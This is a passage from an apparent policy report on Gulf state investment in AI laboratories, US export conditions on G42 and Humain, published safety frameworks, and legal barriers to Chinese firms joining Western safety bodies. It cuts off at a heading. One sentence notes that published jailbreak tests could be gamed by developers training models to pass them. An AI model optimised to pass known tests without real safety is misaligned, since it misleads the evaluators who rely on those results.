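By this standard Gulf investors now have little hold over Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that the company had $131 billion on hand in October, and according to Zinner it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the November share sales. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Gulf News, that investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, so someone else would almost certainly have bought MGX's allocation if it had stayed away.

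Going public also weakens an investor's influence. MGX can now sell its Anthropic shares on the market, but that doesn't change how much cash Anthropic has. A large sale might lower the share price and make it harder to pay staff in stock, which is a milder threat than leaving a funding round far short of its target.

This could change, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for compute at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases on compute and infrastructure. Revenue should cover a good part of either sum. But if investors turned against AI shares for a year or two, a fund still willing to invest would be much harder to replace.

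OpenAI may depend on MGX somewhat more, since it still raises money privately and MGX co-led its latest large round. But MGX's funds are modest compared with what OpenAI raises. According to 卜, who cites Bloomberg, MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year across all its investments, equal to about 8% of OpenAI's March round.

MGX also has to answer to outside investors. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that its new fund drew on them, and 卜 lists pension funds and other large institutions among them. They presumably joined to make money, so MGX would find it awkward to give up a profitable deal over a safety demand. It would be easier if these investors supported the demand.

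### What has MGX asked for?

After the May round, MGX publicly said it was glad to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", The National (2026) reports. (Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers.) In the same sentence, MGX mentioned more computing capacity and the growth of Anthropic's products. Zawya describes the purpose of the round in nearly the same words, so MGX was probably repeating Anthropic's own description.

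That supports something the laboratory already does. Varghese, WIRED and The Intercept have published detailed accounts of Gulf investment, and none describes a Gulf investor asking a laboratory for a safety measure. An investor could have asked privately. Still, the idea that Gulf shareholders will press for safety rests for now on what they could do, rather than on any known request.

MGX does have an unusual reason to try. EnterpriseAM notes that it owns part of all three rivals, whereas investors who back one often seem to be taking sides. Compared with the rival teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, an owner of all three cares less about which one wins and would suffer from a disaster at any of them. MGX could ask all three for the same precaution, so that none would fall behind by agreeing. But the people who run the laboratories still care who wins, and a stake of 1% or 2%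 would not change their minds.

### Does the money strengthen authoritarian governments?

Critics object that Gulf investment makes authoritarian governments richer and gives them influence over the laboratories. Most of the public argument has been about Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned strongly against such governments having AI. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

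Anthropic acted on that view at first. In 2024 it refused Saudi money on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*; The American Bazaar credits CNBC with the original report. But a Gulf investor still acquired a stake that year, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares. Hussain Sajwani, a property developer from Dubai, bought $50 million worth, which he now values at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Sajwani was spending private money, but his purchase shows that a laboratory cannot easily control who buys its shares from an earlier investor.

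In July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes his message. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside", but said a business could hardly follow the rule that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

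Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that gave the investors no formal leverage over Anthropic, but he expected them to gain "soft power" because the implied promise of money in later rounds would make their other requests harder to resist. He worried that the largest sums might be available only to companies that agreed to such requests. He proposed that Anthropic see how much it could raise without agreeing to them, and then "hold firm if they ask".

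Qatar's fund invested within two months, and MGX co-led a funding round the following February. In *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Kurko (2025) calls the change an ethical reversal. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) makes the fullest case against it. The UAE has no free elections, political parties or free press, and the advocacy group Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and runs Abu Dhabi's security and intelligence services, and journalists and researchers have linked him to the hacking and surveillance of dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE was "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He took the investment as a sign that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism came more from cynicism than from a love of democracy.

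The worry about enrichment has largely come true, since MGX has made about $20 billion on paper from Anthropic alone. How much this strengthens the state is harder to judge, because Abu Dhabi was already very rich and its security services did not depend on this profit. Access to the technology may matter more, but it does not require owning shares. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that staff at G42 and MGX can use Claude, as any paying customer can. Amodei had approved of selling to the region as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy and built no data centres there.

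There is less evidence that the money has given Abu Dhabi influence over Anthropic. The Intercept itself judges that the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited. It also points out that a policy paper from Anthropic in May 2026 criticised authoritarian AI at length but concentrated on China and did not mention the Emirati shareholder. The omission might reflect soft power, but the paper was mainly about competition with China, which Anthropic had criticised long before it took money from Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's position on large data centres in the Gulf would be a better test. Amodei wrote that the company had "vociferously" opposed them before 2025, so the suspicion of influence would be much stronger if it fell silent or began to support them after 2026.

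### "Rivals would take the money anyway"

Amodei argued in his defence that refusing alone would achieve little. He would have preferred a rule that stopped every American laboratory from building large data centres in the Gulf. But without a central authority to block them, he said, companies gain by moving ever closer to Gulf governments, in a "race to the bottom". After the attempt at a common rule failed, he saw nothing inconsistent in reluctantly doing what everyone else did.

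He was right about his rivals, since both OpenAI and xAI have taken MGX's money. The argument also had some force in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. It is weaker now because Anthropic has $131 billion and far more demand for its shares than it can meet, so it would not fall behind if it turned down one fund. Anthropic nevertheless accepted MGX's money again in May, and MGX bought more shares in November. A company that has accepted a fund's money once may see no point in refusing it later, even when it no longer needs the money.

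This defence also conflicts with the claim that the investment is harmless. If a laboratory needs Gulf money to keep up, the funds can make demands. The funds have little influence if their money is easy to replace, but then the laboratory could have raised it elsewhere.

The other common reply is that contracts can keep investors passive. Contracts can address formal control, but not the influence that comes from a laboratory's hope of future money. Anthropic's largest partners already hold shares without votes. It could offer a Gulf fund the same class of stock, refuse it a board seat and any confidential information, and cap its stake. Withholding confidential information would matter most when the fund's chairman also runs an intelligence service. The only way for a laboratory to reduce the influence of future money is to spread each round among enough investors that it could do without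 any one of them.

Strict passivity also has a drawback for AI safety, because an investor with no say can't insist on an outside test any more than it can insist on a data centre. The fund can avoid this by announcing its conditions, such as a safety framework and outside testing, before it invests. It wouldn't need a board seat or confidential information, and anyone could check whether it had kept to those conditions.

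Such a rule would probably have the most effect on smaller developers. Varghese reports that MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and Mistral are planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, and that Mistral will have priority access to it. Mistral has far fewer alternatives to MGX than Anthropic does, so MGX would have a good chance of getting a full safety framework from Mistral if it asked. Mistral promised one under the Seoul commitments but had not delivered it as of June.

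## What safety and security conditions have Gulf firms accepted?

So far, Gulf firms have mostly accepted conditions from others, though Gulf funds could attach safety conditions to their own investments. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, and since 2023 it has used that control to set terms for firms in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. This is the closest thing to a tested method of bringing outside firms under shared AI rules.

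Most of the conditions Gulf firms have accepted are security conditions, which protect American technology. They can bar a firm from passing chips to China or installing Chinese equipment, and require it to vet its customers. Safety conditions concern AI models and include tests for dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds and incident reports, so a data centre that meets every security condition could still host a dangerous model.

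### G42 cuts its Chinese ties

G42 built its early business partly with Chinese partners. It used Huawei equipment, worked with the genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and held ByteDance shares through an investment fund. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia in late 2023 because it feared that such ties could let the chips reach China.

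G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, and two months later G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. No published agreement required these steps or gave anyone the right to check them, but the US government could keep withholding chips if it was not satisfied.

G42's break with China may have been incomplete. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, reportedly took over the fund that had held the Chinese shares. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both firms, so the transfer would have moved the ties out of G42 but left them with him. More than two years later, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) still mentioned G42's reported ties to Huawei as a possible reason for American caution.

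### Microsoft as enforcer

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement binds the two companies, which wrote it in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

According to reports at the time, G42 had to remove Chinese equipment, verify its customers' identities and keep Chinese firms from training models on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft was to enforce these terms and could reportedly seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke them. The companies described their aim as secure, trusted and responsible AI, which could include safety, but the terms that became public were nearly all about security.

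Microsoft was well placed to notice a breach because G42 was moving its services to Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft also owned part of G42, so exposing a serious breach would have hurt its own investment, while the harm from a diverted chip or a stolen model would have fallen mostly on others. The US government could impose a stronger sanction by refusing further chip licences.

### The 2025 partnership

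Just before President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the US Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the new arrangement with the UAE promised G42 far more computing power than the old rule would have allowed.

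According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the centrepiece is a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi meant to provide 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, the largest such site outside the United States. Stargate UAE will use one gigawatt of that capacity. In return, the UAE promised to protect American technology from diversion, and its companies agreed to invest more in data centres in the United States.

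The two governments share responsibility for checking compliance, and the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Neither government has published a specific penalty for a breach. US leverage came from older rules that still required Washington's approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

According to Just Security, the department approved no large shipment until November 2025, when it authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Each data centre would have one-fiftieth of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and reportedly acted only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The licences also limited remote access from China to stop Chinese companies from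 renting the chips over the internet.

G42 put its chips under an internal compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. In its announcement of the approval, G42 says the system meets Commerce Department guidelines. Internal checks can find problems early, but outsiders need some way to inspect the results. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that the American deals in the Gulf still need formal governance and oversight mechanisms.

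### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the UAE the export status it reserves for close allies. The UAE is the only country in that group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exempts a chip sale from licensing only if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic, whose chief executive had opposed large data centres in the Gulf, is not on the list. MGX is also not on it, although the department intends to look favourably on licence applications involving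 MGX.

G42 and Core42 will also have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, when their approval expires. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give the US government more oversight of the company. For any new applicant, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

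Under the rule, only a short list of approved entities can get the chips, but firms on the list can buy as many as they like without the security conditions in the earlier licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's briefing, emphasises the restriction to approved entities. Just Security, which criticises the rule, describes the access of the government and G42 as "near-unfettered".

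The most important condition to lapse is probably the limit on remote access from China. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Abu Dhabi does not receive a chip, so the usual export controls may not apply. The US government had limited such access through the individual licences, which G42 no longer needs. General bans on supplying certain users and uses, such as weapons programmes, still apply.

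Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the change will strengthen AI security and has called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits from the rule, but he could be right if G42 comes under American ownership and keeps its compliance system. For now, G42 has given up less than critics of the original deals wanted, and Washington has fewer chances to ask for more. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new regime leaves no room for debate within the administration about licences for such companies.

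| Stage | What G42 or the UAE had to do | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment, 2023–24 | Drop Chinese hardware and investments | No published arrangement | Washington withholds chips |
| Microsoft agreement, 2024 | Remove Chinese equipment and vet customers | Microsoft | Arbitration and damages |
| US-UAE partnership, 2025 | Prevent diversion; invest in the United States | Both governments | No published penalty; Washington can refuse licences |
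| Chip licences, November 2025 | Meet security and reporting terms; limit Chinese remote access | Commerce Department | The department can withdraw or refuse licences |
| July 2026 rule | Supply only approved end users; G42 and Core42 to become American or reapply | Commerce Department | Loss of licence-free access |

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's deal came later. Its AI company Humain launched in May 2025 and spoke of buying 600,000 chips over three years, but the November approval allowed it at most 35,000, less than 6% of that number. Humain's licence set the same general security and reporting requirements as G42's. The Commerce Department was to check compliance, and the main sanction was to refuse further chips. The US and Saudi governments also signed an AI partnership that month, but they have published little about how either side would verify its terms.

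Since July 2026, Humain has formally been under tighter control than G42. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status, so Humain still needs licences for advanced chips, and the US Commerce Department can attach conditions to each licence. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep treating the UAE better than Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both to seek the same status.

In October, the Saudi firm Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the customer trains or runs its own models there, its safety practices will matter more than Humain's. Humain could still ask to see the customer's safety framework before renting out the chips, but neither company is known to have agreed to that.

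Saudi policy on AI safety focuses on how organisations use AI systems. The national data and AI authority published ethics principles in 2023 that call for human oversight, but they are guidance rather than licence conditions. Hussain (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*, describes transport and logistics companies weighing faster automated decisions against human judgment and accountability. That concern is sensible for a port or a railway, but it does not address what a data-centre operator should do about a customer whose model can help someone make a biological weapon.

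### What the Emirati signatories did after Seoul

The clearest safety promises from the Gulf are in the Seoul commitments. The UK and South Korean governments listed two Emirati signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

G42 published its promised Frontier AI Safety Framework on time, on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. The framework, as quoted by The National (2025), commits G42 to monitoring models' capabilities, spotting threats early and using several layers of safeguards. According to G42 (2025), the company also promised independent audits and set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance.

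G42's framework covers biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities. If G42 cannot put the necessary safeguards in place, it must restrict a model's deployment or, where the model is not secure enough, pause further development. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included G42 in its comparison of published frameworks and listed conditions for halting deployment among their common elements. G42's written commitments went further than those of any Chinese signatory by that date, and DeepSeek's policy appears to lack a similar promise to pause.

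G42's framework matters less than it might because G42 mainly hosts computing for other companies, and a policy on the models it develops does not clearly cover those its customers train. If OpenAI trained a dangerous model on chips in Abu Dhabi, the response would depend on OpenAI's framework. G42 could fill this gap by promising to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that have published their own frameworks.

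The Technology Innovation Institute has a weaker record than G42. It does not appear to have published a safety framework for its open-weight Falcon models, while G42 is listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* alongside the leading American developers. Humain did not exist when companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and it has no known published framework of its own.

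### G42 joins the Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia that supports open-weight and open-source models for cyber defence. Nvidia formed the group after the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives the group's mission as ensuring that defenders everywhere have open, frontier tools they can trust and control. Peng Xiao called frontier open models "an essential part" of AI's future, alongside closed ones, with security and "sovereign control" designed in from the start, according to The National (2026).

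This is a security initiative with a possible safety benefit. If members share what they learn from attacks, other companies can protect themselves better. But members have no known duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights, and an alliance that promotes open models has some reason not to require such tests.

The alliance also shows how easily such groups leave out the most important firms. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were absent at the launch, although a longer list from Nvidia includes Amazon. The Chinese developer Z.ai was absent too, even though Hugging Face's use of its model to investigate the attack had helped to inspire the group. G42 therefore joined Microsoft and IBM in a group that did not include Z.ai.

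### How little of the bargain concerns safety

American negotiators got security conditions and investment in return for chips, but do not appear to have asked for safety conditions. The July 2026 rule covers recipients, end users and records in detail, but does not require model testing, thresholds or AI incident reporting.

| Condition | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from reaching China | Required | Required |
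| Avoid Chinese equipment | Required under the Microsoft agreement | No published terms |
| Vet customers | Required under the Microsoft agreement | No published terms |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Its own promise | None known |
| Set thresholds for holding back a model | Its own promise | None known |
| Report serious AI incidents to governments | None known | None known |

Customer checks and records of computing use can serve both security and safety. With them, an operator can spot a hidden Chinese tenant. The same records could also reveal a training run that broke an agreed limit on development. A very large run uses many chips for weeks, so a host could get a first warning without seeing the model itself.

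Washington could still add safety conditions to Humain's next licence, or to any licence G42 applies for in April 2027, since the Commerce Department judges applicants on national security and foreign policy interests as well as their compliance record. Two modest conditions would be to report serious AI incidents at the data centre and to check that customers training frontier models have a safety framework. American companies operating in the Gulf should accept the same conditions, which would otherwise look like a barrier to Gulf competitors.

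The G42 case suggests that safety and security conditions can work while the buyer has no other supplier as good and the seller still controls the next shipment. G42 gave up Chinese hardware when it badly needed American chips. By July 2026 the US government had loosened its control, with no public sign that G42 had accepted stricter terms in return.

### Could the chips still reach China?

American Security Project, a US think tank, describes chip-smuggling networks that Washington has found very hard to stop. But smuggling chips out of a large data centre would be difficult to hide, because inspectors can count the racks. Counting racks would not reveal whether computing power is being rented to Chinese users, which is the more serious risk now that the limits on Chinese remote access no longer apply to G42.

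Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, explains that firms headquartered in China still need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operate. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Dubai would therefore need a licence to import them. Whether it could rent them from an approved host depends much more on the host.

American policy has also become less consistent. In August 2025 Trump allowed sales of some less advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, reports that Gulf governments saw this as a sign of a more transactional approach. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reports that Washington was approving sales to Chinese companies again in November 2026. Policing Gulf data centres makes little sense for chips that Chinese companies can buy directly, but it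 still matters for better chips and for knowing who is training which models.

Critics also worry about uses within the Gulf. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that governments there could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. The July rule does nothing to prevent this, and it lets UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, receive advanced chips without a licence.

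### Ties with both sides

Despite G42's divestment, Gulf states have not fully chosen between the American and Chinese AI industries. The security conditions cover chips, equipment and customers, but hardly touch Chinese models. K2 Think, an open model that MBZUAI released with G42 in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone in Abu Dhabi can use without buying anything from Alibaba.

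Strict conditions can also push buyers towards suppliers that set none. ECFR reports that after the 2023 chip controls, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. The American Security Project thinks broad export controls ceded influence in the region, and warns that Beijing could use Chinese systems in the Gulf for surveillance.

This is a good reason to keep the conditions narrow. Banning Huawei equipment from a data centre full of American chips has a clear security purpose. Requiring Gulf companies to end all contact with Chinese firms would go further than that purpose requires, and would make it harder for them to join safety efforts that include China. The UAE has so far avoided such a demand. According to Just Security, the country offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia in exchange for its new export status.

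### What the Iran war did to the data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Amazon's cloud servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in the summer, according to Just Security. After a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

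Satellite images suggested that construction of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi was continuing despite the fighting. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026. But the war has damaged the Gulf's main selling point, speed. Before the war, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States.

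Just Security tested fairly mild assumptions about the war's effects: a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The delay alone would turn the UAE's two-month advantage over the United States into a four-month disadvantage. Insuring a $5 billion data centre would cost $25 million a year. Together, these effects would probably make building in the UAE less profitable than building in the United States.

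The war made the UAE's data centres less attractive but strengthened the country politically. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its export controls among the reasons for the July rule. The licence conditions therefore lapsed partly for reasons unrelated to how well G42 had kept them.

Missile strikes also complicate any plan to monitor AI development through Gulf hosts. A customer that loses its servers in Abu Dhabi will move its work elsewhere, perhaps within hours, and G42's records of that work will end when it moves. Incident reporting and checks on large training runs would have to continue at the next host, which may be in a country that has agreed to neither.

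## What keeps Chinese firms out of Western-led safety efforts?

G42 gained access to American chips by cutting its ties with China, which no Chinese firm can do. Chinese developers face security lists, export rules and accusations of copying. Some of these have the force of law, while others only make American partners nervous. Still, at least one of these developers once belonged to an American-led AI body.

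### Baidu in the Partnership on AI

Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices for AI and study its effects on society. Baidu joined on 16 October 2018, when the group had more than 70 members, and was the first from mainland China, according to Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group*. In its announcement, the Partnership promised to add more Chinese members and said it expected Baidu's AI leaders to join its working groups, one of which dealt with safety-critical AI.

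Baidu was still the only Chinese member of the Partnership on AI when it left after about 20 months. A blog post by brianobrienny, *Baidu ends participation in AI alliance as US-China relations deteriorate*, reported the departure on 19 June 2020. Baidu blamed the membership fee and its own finances. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Experts thought that tension between the United States and China was the likelier reason for leaving.

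The fee may still have played a part. In a statement quoted by IndiaAI, Baidu said it was still in talks about renewing. On 30 June the Open Invention Network (2020), an American group whose members agree not to sue one another over certain patents, announced that Baidu had joined. Membership is free, which fits Baidu's explanation, but open-source patents are also much less political than AI ethics.

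No other Chinese company followed Baidu into the group, and no project is publicly known to have come from its participation. Still, Baidu's membership shows that an American-led group could admit a large Chinese AI company without legal difficulty, at least before the listings and chip controls of the 2020s.

### Would the Frontier Model Forum admit a Chinese or Gulf firm?

The Frontier Model Forum is the main safety body run by the leading American developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Its *Membership* page listed those four plus Amazon and Meta in mid-2025, and no later addition is known.

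The Forum's published membership rules do not mention nationality. Applicants must show they can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside evaluation, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. They must also help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

The capability test is fairly generous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer less than a year behind the leaders can qualify. The US government estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind, which would put them within that limit.

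DeepSeek now has a plausible case for joining, on paper, because of its December risk policy and the outside assessment it commissioned. Alibaba and Z.ai would probably need to publish a safety framework first. G42 already has one, and could argue that hosting other companies' models counts as deploying them at scale. MGX neither builds nor deploys models, so it has no obvious way to qualify.

The people who run the Forum are a bigger obstacle than its rules. Its board is made up of representatives of its members, and three of those members now use the Forum against Chinese competitors. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They would probably not want a firm they suspect of copying to see that information.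 The Forum could handle copying and safety in separate groups, but only if its members wanted a Chinese firm to join enough to set them up.

American and Chinese companies do belong to some of the same less sensitive bodies. In October, Ant Group joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents and whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How much do the barriers forbid?

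| Barrier | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force, with frequent changes to the chip rules | Forbid some private transfers of technology without a licence |
| Entity List | Z.ai listed since January 2025 | Forbids most private transfers of American technology to Z.ai without a licence |
| Pentagon list | Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent listed; Alibaba is suing | Makes cooperation risky, mainly for Pentagon suppliers |
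| Refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers | Company policy at Anthropic | Complicates testing and sours relations |
| Distillation accusations | Unresolved | Sour relations |
| Competition law | Applies to rivals of any nationality | Makes agreed limits risky; hardly affects testing |

**Export controls** cover chips, software and unpublished technical know-how, but not publicly available material. An American laboratory can publish a test for biological risks for DeepSeek to use. It can also download DeepSeek's weights, test them and publish the results. But private advice on fixing a weakness may count as an export of technology. Whether the laboratory then needs a licence depends on the technology and who receives it.

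The rules also change often. When the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it dropped a planned control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. When Graylin and colleagues wrote in July 2026, a replacement was still pending, and the department aimed to issue it by the end of September. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write tighter limits on chip exports to China into law, had also been proposed in Congress. A company planning a two-year testing project with a Chinese partner can't be sure the same rules will apply when it ends.

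EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a November agreement among nine allied governments to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The accord as reported does not prohibit safety cooperation, but it could make a smaller ally more reluctant to host joint tests, especially if the governments come to treat test methods as technology that needs protecting.

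**The Entity List** matters most for Z.ai. The Commerce Department added the company, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. At the time, the company was the only Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments.

Companies need a licence to send Z.ai anything covered by American export rules, including ordinary technology that other Chinese companies can buy without one. Anthropic would probably need a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished set of jailbreak tests, but might not need one to send the same tests to Moonshot. Anthropic could publish the tests instead, but then developers could train their models to pass them. Another option is to work together on technical standards, because the Commerce Department has exempted some lower-level technology that companies share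 while drafting them.

The listing does not stop anyone from attending a workshop with Z.ai, reading its test results or using its open models. Hugging Face used one of those models, GLM-5.2, to defend itself in July, a year and a half after the listing.

### The Pentagon's list

In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list. The additions were 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Tencent had been on the list since 2025 (O'Keeffe, 2026).

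A Pentagon listing brings no direct sanctions. The Pentagon cannot buy from a listed company, and from 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products bought through other suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). Testing Alibaba's Qwen models or sharing incident information with Baidu is not a sale to the Pentagon, so the law does not restrict such safety cooperation.

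The danger for American companies comes from the law's indirect effects. Since 30 June the Pentagon has had to avoid contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). Alibaba dropped dozens of lobbyists. If a joint safety organisation hired a lobbyist to press Baidu's case in Washington, a member that used the same lobbyist could lose Pentagon business. Morrison Foerster also warns that the Treasury might add listed companies to its own list, which restricts American investment in them. Liu (2026) reports in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that Chinese companies also fear such tougher sanctions.

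Holland & Knight advises companies with any link to Pentagon contracting to screen their business relationships. A cautious compliance department following this advice may turn down a workshop with a Chinese firm even when the law allows it, because the workshop brings in no revenue and a mistake could lose the company a contract.

On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose stopped the government from enforcing the lobbying ban against companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order is preliminary. Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) reports that the court will decide separately whether Alibaba comes off the list. As these reports describe the order, the ban would still apply to lobbying for Baidu and Tencent.

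### How strong is the evidence of military ties?

The Pentagon's stated case against Alibaba is that it has ties to the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and that it contributes to the country's defence industry through its affiliation with the industry ministry, MIIT. Tang (2026) reports in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that the company says it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the commission. Its lawyers argue that being regulated by MIIT does not make Alibaba an affiliate, since every company operating in China, including American ones, has to obey the ministry.

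That is a good answer to the argument about MIIT, because if regulation by the ministry were enough, the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese technology company. O'Keeffe similarly argues that "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of making private companies work with the armed forces, could in theory justify listing nearly any Chinese company with business in the United States. The policy is a reason for caution about what Alibaba might have to do, but it is weak evidence of anything the company has done so far.

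In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo with a more specific accusation, that Alibaba had given technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. If true, this is far more serious than the affiliations in the Pentagon's case. Alibaba denied it, and outsiders can't check it because the underlying intelligence is not public.

Baidu has also rejected its listing as baseless, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Tencent is seeking removal from the list, and one of its lobbyists, the former White House official John McEntee, told O'Keeffe that by the same logic Ford and GM would be American military companies.

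Courts have ruled both for and against companies challenging the list. The drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025 and appealed. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reports that WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug research and manufacturing company added in June, came off the list under a court order in November. It says the judge found that the Pentagon had mistaken the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned. A fund can put 10% of its money into a large company and own only a tiny fraction of it.

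A place on the list is therefore weak evidence that a company's AI team works for the armed forces, and removal from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't. An American partner would do better to ask how much a given exchange could add to Chinese military capability. A shared definition of a serious incident would add almost nothing, but private help making a model better at finding software vulnerabilities could add a lot.

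### Customers that American laboratories turn away

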